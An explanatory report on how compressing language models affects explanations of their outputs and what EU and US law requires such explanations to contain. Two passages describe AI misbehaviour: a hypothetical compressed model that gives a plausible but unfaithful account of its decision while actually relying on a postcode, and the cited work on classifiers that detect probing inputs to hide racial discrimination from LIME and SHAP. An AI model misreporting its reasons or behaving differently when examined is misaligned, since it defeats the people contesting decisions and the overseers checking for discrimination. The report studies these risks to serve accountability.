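# Explaining Deployed Language Models: What Is Required, and Whether Compression Degrades the Explanations

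## What does it mean to explain a language model, and what does compression do to it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such models to sort and summarise documents and to support decisions, and the law requires some of these organisations to give the people affected an account of the outcome. Explaining a language model means giving such an account by identifying what in the input, the network or the surrounding system led to the output.

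Large models are expensive to run, so engineers compress them by storing their numbers with fewer bits (quantization), deleting parts of them (pruning) or training smaller models to imitate them (distillation). The original model has the precision and size at which its developers trained or validated it. An explanation describes how a model reached its answer, and a compressed model may give nearly the same answers as its original but reach them differently.

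### From a letter to a decision

Suppose a lender uses an assistant to sort application letters into "approve", "refer" (to a human officer) and "decline". One letter contains the sentences "I have worked for the same firm for six years. I missed two card payments last spring." The assistant runs on a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. The example sizes in this section come from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists its dimensions.

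A program called a tokenizer first cuts the letter into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. The model turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers, called the token's residual stream, and each of its 36 layers updates the list by adding to those numbers. The values a layer adds depend on weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every letter, and on activations, which the network computes from those weights for this particular letter.

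Each layer works in two stages. In the attention stage, 64 attention heads run in parallel. For each token, a head calculates how much to take from that token and each earlier one, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token's list. One head might carry information from "missed" to "payments", so that the numbers at "payments" represent a payment that did not arrive. The feed-forward stage then processes each token's list separately. It multiplies the list by large weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back. In gpt-oss-120b this stage is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer has 128 parallel feed-forward blocks and a small router selects four of them for each token. The feed-forward blocks hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights, while attention holds fewer than one billion, and this imbalance explains much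 of what engineers choose to compress.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score z(i) for every token i in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores to probabilities with p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the letter above, the result might be 0.48 for "decline", 0.41 for "refer" and 0.06 for "approve", with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. The software picks the most probable token. Many recent models, including gpt-oss, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The software adds each token they write to the input and runs the whole calculation again.

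### Four kinds of explanation

The applicant asks why the lender declined. Four rather different things could serve as a reply.

- An attribution gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the output: "missed" scores high, "six years" scores below zero because it counted against "decline".
- A self-explanation is the model's own account, either in words ("the applicant missed two card payments") or as a counterfactual example, a minimally edited letter that makes the model answer differently, such as one without the sentence about payments.
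- An account in terms of internal features and circuits points inside the network, to a direction in the activations that tends to stand for missed payments (a feature) and to the heads and feed-forward blocks that together turn it into "decline" (a circuit).
- Documentation describes the whole system instead of the one letter: which model the lender runs, on what data its developers trained and tested it, and when a human officer steps in.

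Compression affects all four, documentation included, since test results in the file may describe a model that the lender no longer runs.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

An explanation can be good in three separate senses. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed to produce the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, or how closely it matches the reasons a human would give. Agreement is how similar the compressed model's explanation is to the original model's for the same input.

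An explanation can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose the compressed assistant still declines the letter, but its output now depends mainly on the postcode in the letterhead. An attribution that ranks the postcode first is faithful, but it agrees poorly with the original's attribution, and a loan officer would find the postcode a strange reason to refuse credit. If someone then asks the compressed model for its reasons and it repeats the original's sentence about missed payments word for word, the explanation agrees perfectly with the original's and satisfies the officer, but it is wrong because the decision now depends mainly on the postcode.

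Researchers therefore measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, tested faithfulness by deleting the words that an attribution ranked highest and recording how far the model's confidence fell. For plausibility, they compared the attributions with passages that four human annotators had marked as relevant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, agreement between the annotators was 0.66 on one set of easy science questions and 0.29 on a set of yes/no questions, so plausibility is an imprecise measure even before compression. When the researchers removed attention layers from five models, faithfulness sometimes changed considerably while accuracy remained stable.

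Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* that no quantization method they tried was best on all three of task accuracy, self-explanation quality and self-explanation faithfulness. This is to be expected because developers tune and select compressed models for accurate predictions, without rewarding truthful explanations of those predictions.

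### Quantization

Quantization keeps the architecture and every weight, but stores each weight less exactly, commonly with 8 or 4 bits where the original used 16. The basic method is round-to-nearest. It takes a group of weights, often 128 of them, finds the largest absolute value, and lays an evenly spaced grid out to that value. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

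where N is the number of bits and Δ the spacing of the grid. Take a group of four weights: −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and −0.04. At 8 bits the spacing is 0.00625, and 0.12 becomes 0.119. At 4 bits the spacing is 0.10, and the group becomes −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. If the largest weight had been −3.20, the 4-bit spacing would have been 0.40 and the two smallest weights would both have become zero. One extreme value thus coarsens the grid for all its neighbours, which, as Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains, is what makes 4 bits so much harder than 8.

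GPTQ and AWQ are the two best-known refinements. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) measures rounding error in a layer's output rather than in its weights. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the network and records the inputs X that reach each layer. It then looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's output with the original weights W and its output with the quantized ones. It rounds the weight matrix one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the new error as possible. For example, if rounding a weight from 0.33 to 0.30 makes an output too small, GPTQ slightly raises the remaining weights whose inputs usually rise together with that weight's input. GPTQ quantized models with 175 billion parameters in about four GPU-hours.

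Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) relies on the finding that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the weights matter far more than the rest. These weights can be identified by their large incoming activations, but not reliably by their own size. AWQ multiplies them by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching inputs by s, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error by roughly that factor. With s = 2, the weight −0.04 in the example becomes −0.08, rounds to −0.10 and acts as −0.05, whereas plain rounding made it zero. Lin and colleagues tested the method at 3 bits on OPT-6.7B, an older open model. Using s = 2 for the most important 1 per cent of channels (weights that share one input) cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the 16-bit model.

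On newer models at 4 bits, GPTQ's gains over round-to-nearest are less regular. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 16-bit model scored 72.8, the round-to-nearest version with 4-bit integers 69.4 and the GPTQ version 70.3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 16-bit model scored 85.1, but round-to-nearest did better than GPTQ, with 81.8 against 80.5. Results can also differ within the same number format. In *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, Kang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared two conversions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to the same 4-bit format; one solved 94.8 per cent of GSM8K and the other 91.0. Anyone who reports how well explanations survive quantization therefore has to name the method and the format, not just the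 number of bits. For GPTQ they also have to name the calibration text, because Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can overfit to it.

Quantizing the weights mainly saves memory, which in turn makes the model faster. A model with 175 billion parameters takes 350 GB at 16 bits per weight and roughly 88 GB at 4. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the weights again for every token, and this reading limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Lin and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 3.2 to 3.3 times over a standard 16-bit implementation on desktop, laptop and mobile chips. Some methods also quantize the activations, which makes the arithmetic faster too.

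### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the layout of the network alone. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute value. It works on small networks and, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), performs poorly on large ones. Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, ranks each weight by its size times the strength of the input it meets:

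score(i, j) = |w(i, j)| · ‖x(j)‖

Here w(i, j) connects input j to output i, and ‖x(j)‖ is the norm of that input over a calibration set. A weight of 0.12 on an input of strength 5 scores 0.60, while a weight of −0.80 on an input of strength 0.1 scores 0.08, so magnitude pruning would delete the first weight and Wanda the second. Wanda compares scores separately for each output and needs no retraining. SparseGPT applies to pruning the approach that GPTQ uses for rounding. It removes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones to restore the layer's output, which takes more computation. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) recounts a comparison in which a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with half its weights removed by Wanda matched the full model on tasks given without worked examples.

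Unstructured pruning often does not make a model faster, even when it removes half the weights, because ordinary processors cannot easily skip zeros scattered at random, as Tropeano and colleagues point out. Removing whole structures does make it faster. The layer-removal method they used scores each attention layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output, so layers that hardly change their input score near zero and are removed first.

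Removing attention layers can reduce accuracy much less than removing feed-forward layers. Tropeano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Mistral 7B in which removing eight attention layers lowered average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight feed-forward layers lowered it to 0.534. Removing an attention layer also removes the need for its cache of earlier tokens, and these caches take up a large share of memory when inputs are long. In a model shaped like gpt-oss-120b, the cache would account for nearly all the memory saved, since attention makes up less than one per cent of the weights.

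Quantization and unstructured pruning alter heads and blocks but don't remove any, so an analyst explaining the model can compare head 12 of layer 20 before and after compression. Layer removal deletes some heads and blocks, so that comparison isn't always possible. If the head that linked "missed" to "payments" was in a deleted layer, either other heads carry that information or the model no longer uses it.

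### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the behaviour of a teacher. The teacher's probabilities are the richer signal. For the letter above they tell the student that "decline" beat "refer" by only 0.48 to 0.41, and training then shrinks the gap between the two models' distributions, usually measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_student(v) · log( p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) )

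The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the distributions match. The other signal is text the teacher generates. A student trained on the word "decline" learns nothing about how probable the teacher's other possible answers were, unless the developer samples many answers to the same letter. Text is easier to obtain because it doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.

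To train its V4 models, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) had a student model write passages and teacher models supply their full probability distributions at each position. Training minimises a weighted sum of the divergences between the student's distribution and the teachers'. Estimating the divergence from the sampled token alone takes less computation, but DeepSeek rejected this method because the estimates are noisy and often destabilise training. One student learned from more than ten teachers, each specialised in a field such as mathematics or coding. The purpose was to merge their skills, so distillation does not always mean compression. The abstract of the gpt-oss model card (Agarwal, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) also lists large-scale distillation among the training methods.

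A student smaller than its teacher uses proportionally less memory and time. Its internal computation could be entirely different, because it has its own weights, often has fewer layers, and is trained only to match the teacher's outputs. Head 12 of layer 20 in the teacher, for example, may have no counterpart in the student. Developers also combine methods. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish-language model made by pruning structures from a larger one and then distilling.

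### Models released at low precision

Until recently, developers published 16-bit models and others quantized them. Developers now release many of the largest open models already quantized. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss with its expert weights in MXFP4. This format stores weights as four-bit numbers in blocks of 32, and each block shares one 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model's file is 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80 GB chip. It would be about 218 GiB if all the weights were 16-bit.

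Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, followed in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, gives its size as about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, which has the same number of parameters but was released in 8-bit form. In July 2026, Moonshot released K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among the newer models whose developers released quantized weights.

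These developers use quantization-aware training, in which the network trains with rounded weights, rather than simply rounding a finished model. In DeepSeek's version, the training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of each expert weight, rounds it to 4 bits for every forward pass, and applies the resulting update to the master copy. The model runs directly on the 4-bit weights when it generates text during reinforcement learning and in deployment. Moonshot says it trains this way because reasoning models write very long outputs, on which ordinary quantization often greatly reduces accuracy. All of Moonshot's published benchmark scores for K2 Thinking come from the 4-bit model.

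Only some of the weights in such a "4-bit" model are stored at 4 bits. Jokar's survey of the released files shows that gpt-oss and K2 Thinking quantize the experts and leave attention, the router, the embeddings and the output matrix at higher precision, while DeepSeek keeps most of its other weights at 8 bits. Release practices also vary. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team published an AWQ version of its Qwen3-32B model, which users can still compare with the original.

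A lender that downloads gpt-oss or K3 has no such pair of original and compressed models. Any master copy the developer has was used only for training, and nobody tested or deployed it, so the low-precision model is the original for these releases. Researchers already treat released low-precision models this way. *VR-SparseQuant* compresses the MiniMax and DeepSeek models further and compares the results with the released quantized files, and Kang and colleagues used an 8-bit model as their reference. The lender can still test whether an explanation is faithful, because that requires only the model it runs. It can measure agreement only if it compresses the model again, or fine-tunes a 16-bit copy on its own letters and converts the result back to 4 bits.

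## Where do laws and regulators require an explanation, and what must it contain?

Neither the European Union nor the United States gives people a general right to an explanation of a language model's output. Whether the loan applicant can demand one depends on where the lender operates, what it refused and how much of the decision it left to software. In the EU, the applicant can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the assistant effectively made the decision, and may be able to demand one under the AI Act if an officer made it with the assistant's help. A US lender has to give reasons for refusing credit whatever tools it used. Other duties are owed to professionals or authorities. For example, makers of clinical software explain recommendations to doctors, and banks document their models for supervisors, although US guidance on this documentation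 has excluded generative AI since April 2026.

The GDPR and the US credit rules are the strictest, because both require an explanation of what actually produced the decision. An explanation taken from a version of the model that didn't make the decision could fail that standard, even if it sounds sensible.

### Why legislators require reasons

The usual justification for requiring an explanation is that people cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, adds that they also cannot spot errors or discrimination. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to know depends on the right they want to exercise. They need to see errors to have them corrected, and they need to know which factors counted to challenge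 discrimination. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) tells businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. BEUC also expects that having to disclose their criteria will deter companies from using discriminatory ones.

Professional responsibility is a separate reason to require an explanation. A doctor who follows a program's recommendation is still responsible for the patient, and so needs some way to check the recommendation. Here the explanation goes to the doctor, and the patient may never see it.

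These purposes do not all require the same thing of an explanation. Suppose again that the compressed assistant declines the letter mainly because of the postcode, and the lender tells the applicant that the reason was two missed payments. The applicant might spend weeks collecting bank statements to dispute the payments, and nobody would ask whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. Contesting a decision and detecting discrimination therefore require faithful explanations. A doctor, by contrast, can check a recommended dose against the patient's record and a clinical guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it.

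### The GDPR: the procedure "actually applied"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to supply the same kind of information without a request.

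The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years over whether people had a right to an explanation. Two judgments of the EU's highest court have largely settled that question.

The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), concerned a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. The agency supplied a score and a bank refused the loan, which raised the question of who had made an automated decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract, as quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank would have had little to disclose about the score. The reasoning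 probably matters to the example lender too, although *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies. If officers almost always follow the assistant's "decline", Article 22 may still apply even though they sign the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much a controller must disclose, a question *SCHUFA* had left open. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for the logic involved, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate. An expert appointed by a second court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula,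 the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores produced under the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could verify this information.

The Court of Justice instead confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it gave. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The controller must still give an explanation when the system is complex. For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed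 the result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual example. The lender might tell the applicant that the assistant would have answered "refer" if the letter had mentioned one missed payment instead of two.

For compressed models, the word "actually" matters as much as intelligibility, which gets most of the attention in commentary on the case. The account CK received did not match the profiling that led to her refusal, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. A lender that runs a 4-bit assistant but generates its explanations with the 16-bit original risks the same kind of mismatch. The Court did not consider such a case, but it is hard to say that an explanation drawn from a model that did not process the applicant's letter describes the procedure actually applied. To rely on that explanation, the lender would need evidence that the two models use the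 letter in the same way.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. The Court held that a controller making this argument must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then balances the interests and decides what the person may see. It also ruled that EU law precludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender might therefore withhold its weights and prompts from the applicant but still have to show them to a judge, who could appoint an expert to test whether the explanation is faithful.

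These provisions remain in force. The EU is considering amending the GDPR in a separate legislative package, and the consultancy usd and the law firm Freshfields both expect agreement on it in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Act: one duty postponed, one left behind

The AI Act contains two explanation duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 covers the system as a whole. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, among other things, the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured in testing and, where applicable, any technical means of explaining the output. Article 13 does not entitle the person whose application the system processed to any information.

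Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's page with the text as amended in July 2026, the right applies when the deployer makes a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The deployer must give the person a "clear and meaningful" account of the system's part in the decision and the main grounds for it. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems or high-risk systems that fall only under Annex I, the list of product safety laws, so a patient generally cannot use Article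 86 to ask about a diagnostic program regulated as a medical device.

#### Did Article 86 move with the other high-risk duties?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. These sections, including Article 13 in Section 2, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems classified as high-risk because of product safety law. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, at least formally, because it is in Chapter IX, to which the amendment gives no new date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this general date stands for every provision without a specific one. Austria's Sozialministerium had already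 given the same date for Article 86 in its 2025 manual for consumers, based on its understanding of the original Act.

Whether anyone can use the right yet is less clear, for two reasons. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and almost all of Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, has been postponed. The bigger obstacle is the amended Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new dates, it applies "this Regulation", without singling out Chapter III, to operators, including deployers, only if the systems later undergo significant design changes. Every Annex III system now in use entered service before December 2027, so on a literal reading no deployer owes an explanation under Article 86 for such a system today. Public authorities must bring the systems meant for them into compliance by 2 August 2030, even without a design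 change.

A court could reasonably reject that reading and conclude that the grace period was never meant to suspend an individual's right to an explanation. The recital on the grace period mainly concerns additional requirements and certification for providers, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the period as relief from "the high-risk obligations". Until a court or the Commission settles this, a cautious deployer would prepare to answer requests for explanations, while an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR wherever it applies. A significant design change after the relevant date also ends the grace period, which could matter to anyone who compresses a system after that date.

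People may also not know they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or assist decisions about them. That duty has been deferred because it is in Section 3, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it as subject to a grace period.

#### What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

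Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that it therefore does not apply where the GDPR explanation is available. On that reading, Article 86 matters mainly when a human officer really decides with the assistant's help, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. *SCHUFA* has narrowed that gap, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect given the GDPR.

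How much a deployer must reveal under Article 86 is also open to dispute. BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should guide its interpretation, because both provisions use the word "meaningful" and both exist to help people exercise other rights. It wants deployers to explain, without being asked, the system's purpose, the specific data used and how that data led to the outcome. The wording also supports a narrower reading. A lender could describe "the role of the AI system" by telling the applicant that the assistant recommended "decline" and an officer reviewed the letter. It could then list missed payments as a main element of the decision. That might satisfy the text without revealing that the postcode drove the recommendation. BEUC's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the judgment it relies on interpreted only the GDPR.

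### Credit decisions in the United States

The US rule is older and applies whether or not a decision is automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application or takes other adverse action to give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell them how to get one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains that even an informal inquiry can create this duty. For example, a lender has denied an application if it evaluates someone's information and tells them it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

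Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It is not enough to state that the applicant failed to meet the creditor's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help. It also requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the creditor "actually considered or scored". The creditor must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant might not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

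This requires faithfulness and a fairly modest degree of intelligibility. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. If a postcode was a principal reason, the creditor would have to include it in the notice, and might then face questions under the same Act's ban on discrimination.

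For traditional scorecards, the official interpretation describes two ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant receives 12 points for payment history, where those who narrowly passed average 30, and 15 points for length of employment, where they average 20. Payment history is 18 points below average and length of employment is 5 below, so payment history comes first. Comparing with all applicants instead might give a different order, so even with a fully transparent scorecard, the principal reason depends partly on which average the lender uses.

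A language model does not provide a list of points, so if its output decides the application, the lender has to estimate which parts of the letter mattered, either with an attribution method or by editing the letter and running the model again. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a complex algorithm does not excuse a creditor from giving specific reasons, even if the creditor does not understand its own model. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) states that creditors may not rely on the bureau's sample form by ticking a box when none of the listed reasons fits.

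The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars interpreted duties that exist elsewhere, and as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out, the withdrawals left the statutes, the regulations and the official interpretations of the regulations unchanged. Lenders have lost the bureau's clearest statement about algorithms and may see less enforcement, but they must still state the principal reasons accurately.

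### Clinical software and the FDA

An explanation helps determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a medical program as a device, though the FDA does not require one for every medical program. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports health professionals' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a professional. The fourth condition is that the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

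To meet this condition, the software's developer has to explain both the individual recommendation and the system. In its guidance of September 2022, the FDA advised developers to describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations, the data used to develop the software and the results of clinical validation. It also advised them to show the relevant patient information and flag anything missing. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition comes from the statute. A program that fails the condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

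When the software is a language model, "basis" could mean either the computation that produced the recommendation or the evidence that supports it. The second reading fits the statute's purpose better, because it lets a doctor check the recommendation. If a model recommends a lower dose and cites the patient's kidney function and the relevant guideline, the doctor can verify both, even if the model produced the recommendation mainly from the name of the drug. The condition therefore requires an explanation that a professional can check, but not necessarily one that is faithful to the model's computation. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a fluent rationale could persuade a hurried doctor to accept a recommendation without checking it, which is the reliance the statute is meant to prevent.

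### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors care about the whole system. From 2011, the main US document was the letter SR 11-7, in which the Federal Reserve expected banks to test whether a model's design was sound, monitor its results and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination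 guidance on credit scoring models.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", with principles for AI to follow in later guidance. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other AI models remain covered. The example assistant uses a generative model as a classifier to pick one of three labels. A small model trained only to assign those labels would probably be covered, while gpt-oss doing the same job probably would not. The exclusion does not release a bank from Regulation B.

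### State law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad US state law of its kind. As originally enacted, it required organisations that use high-risk AI for important decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing and health care to explain adverse decisions to the people affected. The explanation had to give the principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data it processed. People could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law went beyond Regulation B by covering the system's contribution as well as the reasons for the decision. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and took it up again in its 2026 session, so the current statute may differ from this description.

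California's privacy regulations will also require explanations from 1 January 2027. Businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions, such as hiring, will have to tell people, on request, how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them.

### Can an explanation added afterwards meet these duties?

Nearly all explanations of language models are post-hoc, meaning that developers train a model for accuracy and someone then uses a separate method to explain what it did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes this practice for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that organisations should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards with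 few factors.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it simplifies. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with a model's predictions 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and people cannot easily tell which one. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation may use different factors from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that depended on race, and many readers concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS might instead have used age and criminal history in a way the approximation could not capture.

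She also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, she often finds little or no difference in accuracy. On criminal records from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

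Rudin's argument is weaker for letters than for tables, because her strongest evidence concerns data whose columns already have meanings, and no short list of rules reads free text as well as a language model does. Her argument still has force, because a lender could use the model only to extract facts from the letter, such as the number of missed payments and the years of employment, and pass them to an ordinary scorecard. An officer could check the extracted facts against the letter, and the scorecard would provide exact reasons. The language model might still make extraction errors, but it would no longer weigh the factors. For many credit decisions this seems better than asking a language model for the verdict.

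Another reply is that some post-hoc explanations aren't approximations. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), proposed giving people counterfactual examples. Suppose the lender deletes the sentence about missed payments and the assistant then answers "refer". The statement "without this sentence, the assistant would have answered 'refer'" is true of that model, and a court's expert can confirm it by running the model again. The passage in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* about variations in a person's data also lends some support to this kind of explanation.

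A weakness of counterfactuals is that there are usually many for the same decision. Deleting the postcode might also change the answer, so a lender that reports only the missed payments is telling the truth selectively. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) applies this criticism to both European and US practice. Any method that highlights a few factors lets the decision-maker choose which ones, and advice that looks useful may be impossible or harmful for a particular applicant to follow.

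Discretion over how to produce an explanation matters most when the organisation giving it could lose a lawsuit over it. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), argue that such an organisation can choose the method and settings that give the most convenient result, and that the recipient has no reference answer to compare it with. Deliberate deception is also possible. LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods, make many altered copies of an input and measure how the model's output changes. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the altered copies and did not discriminate on them. The attributions often pointed to an irrelevant feature instead of race, and the deception worked more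 reliably on LIME than on SHAP.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing of accuracy matters more in medicine than explanation. He notes that doctors have long prescribed effective drugs whose mechanisms nobody understood. This is a serious argument about how to choose clinical tools, but it helps a lender much less, because Regulation B requires reasons for each individual refusal, however well the lender has tested its model.

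None of the laws described here bans post-hoc explanation. The CFPB's 2022 circular came closest to addressing it, warning in a footnote that such methods only approximate a model, that creditors must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular is no longer in effect, but its reasoning follows from the rule that reasons must be accurate. A post-hoc explanation can therefore meet the stricter duties if the organisation has tested its faithfulness on the model that made the decision. Without such a test, Rudin's objection holds, and the organisation has no grounds to believe the reasons it gives people.

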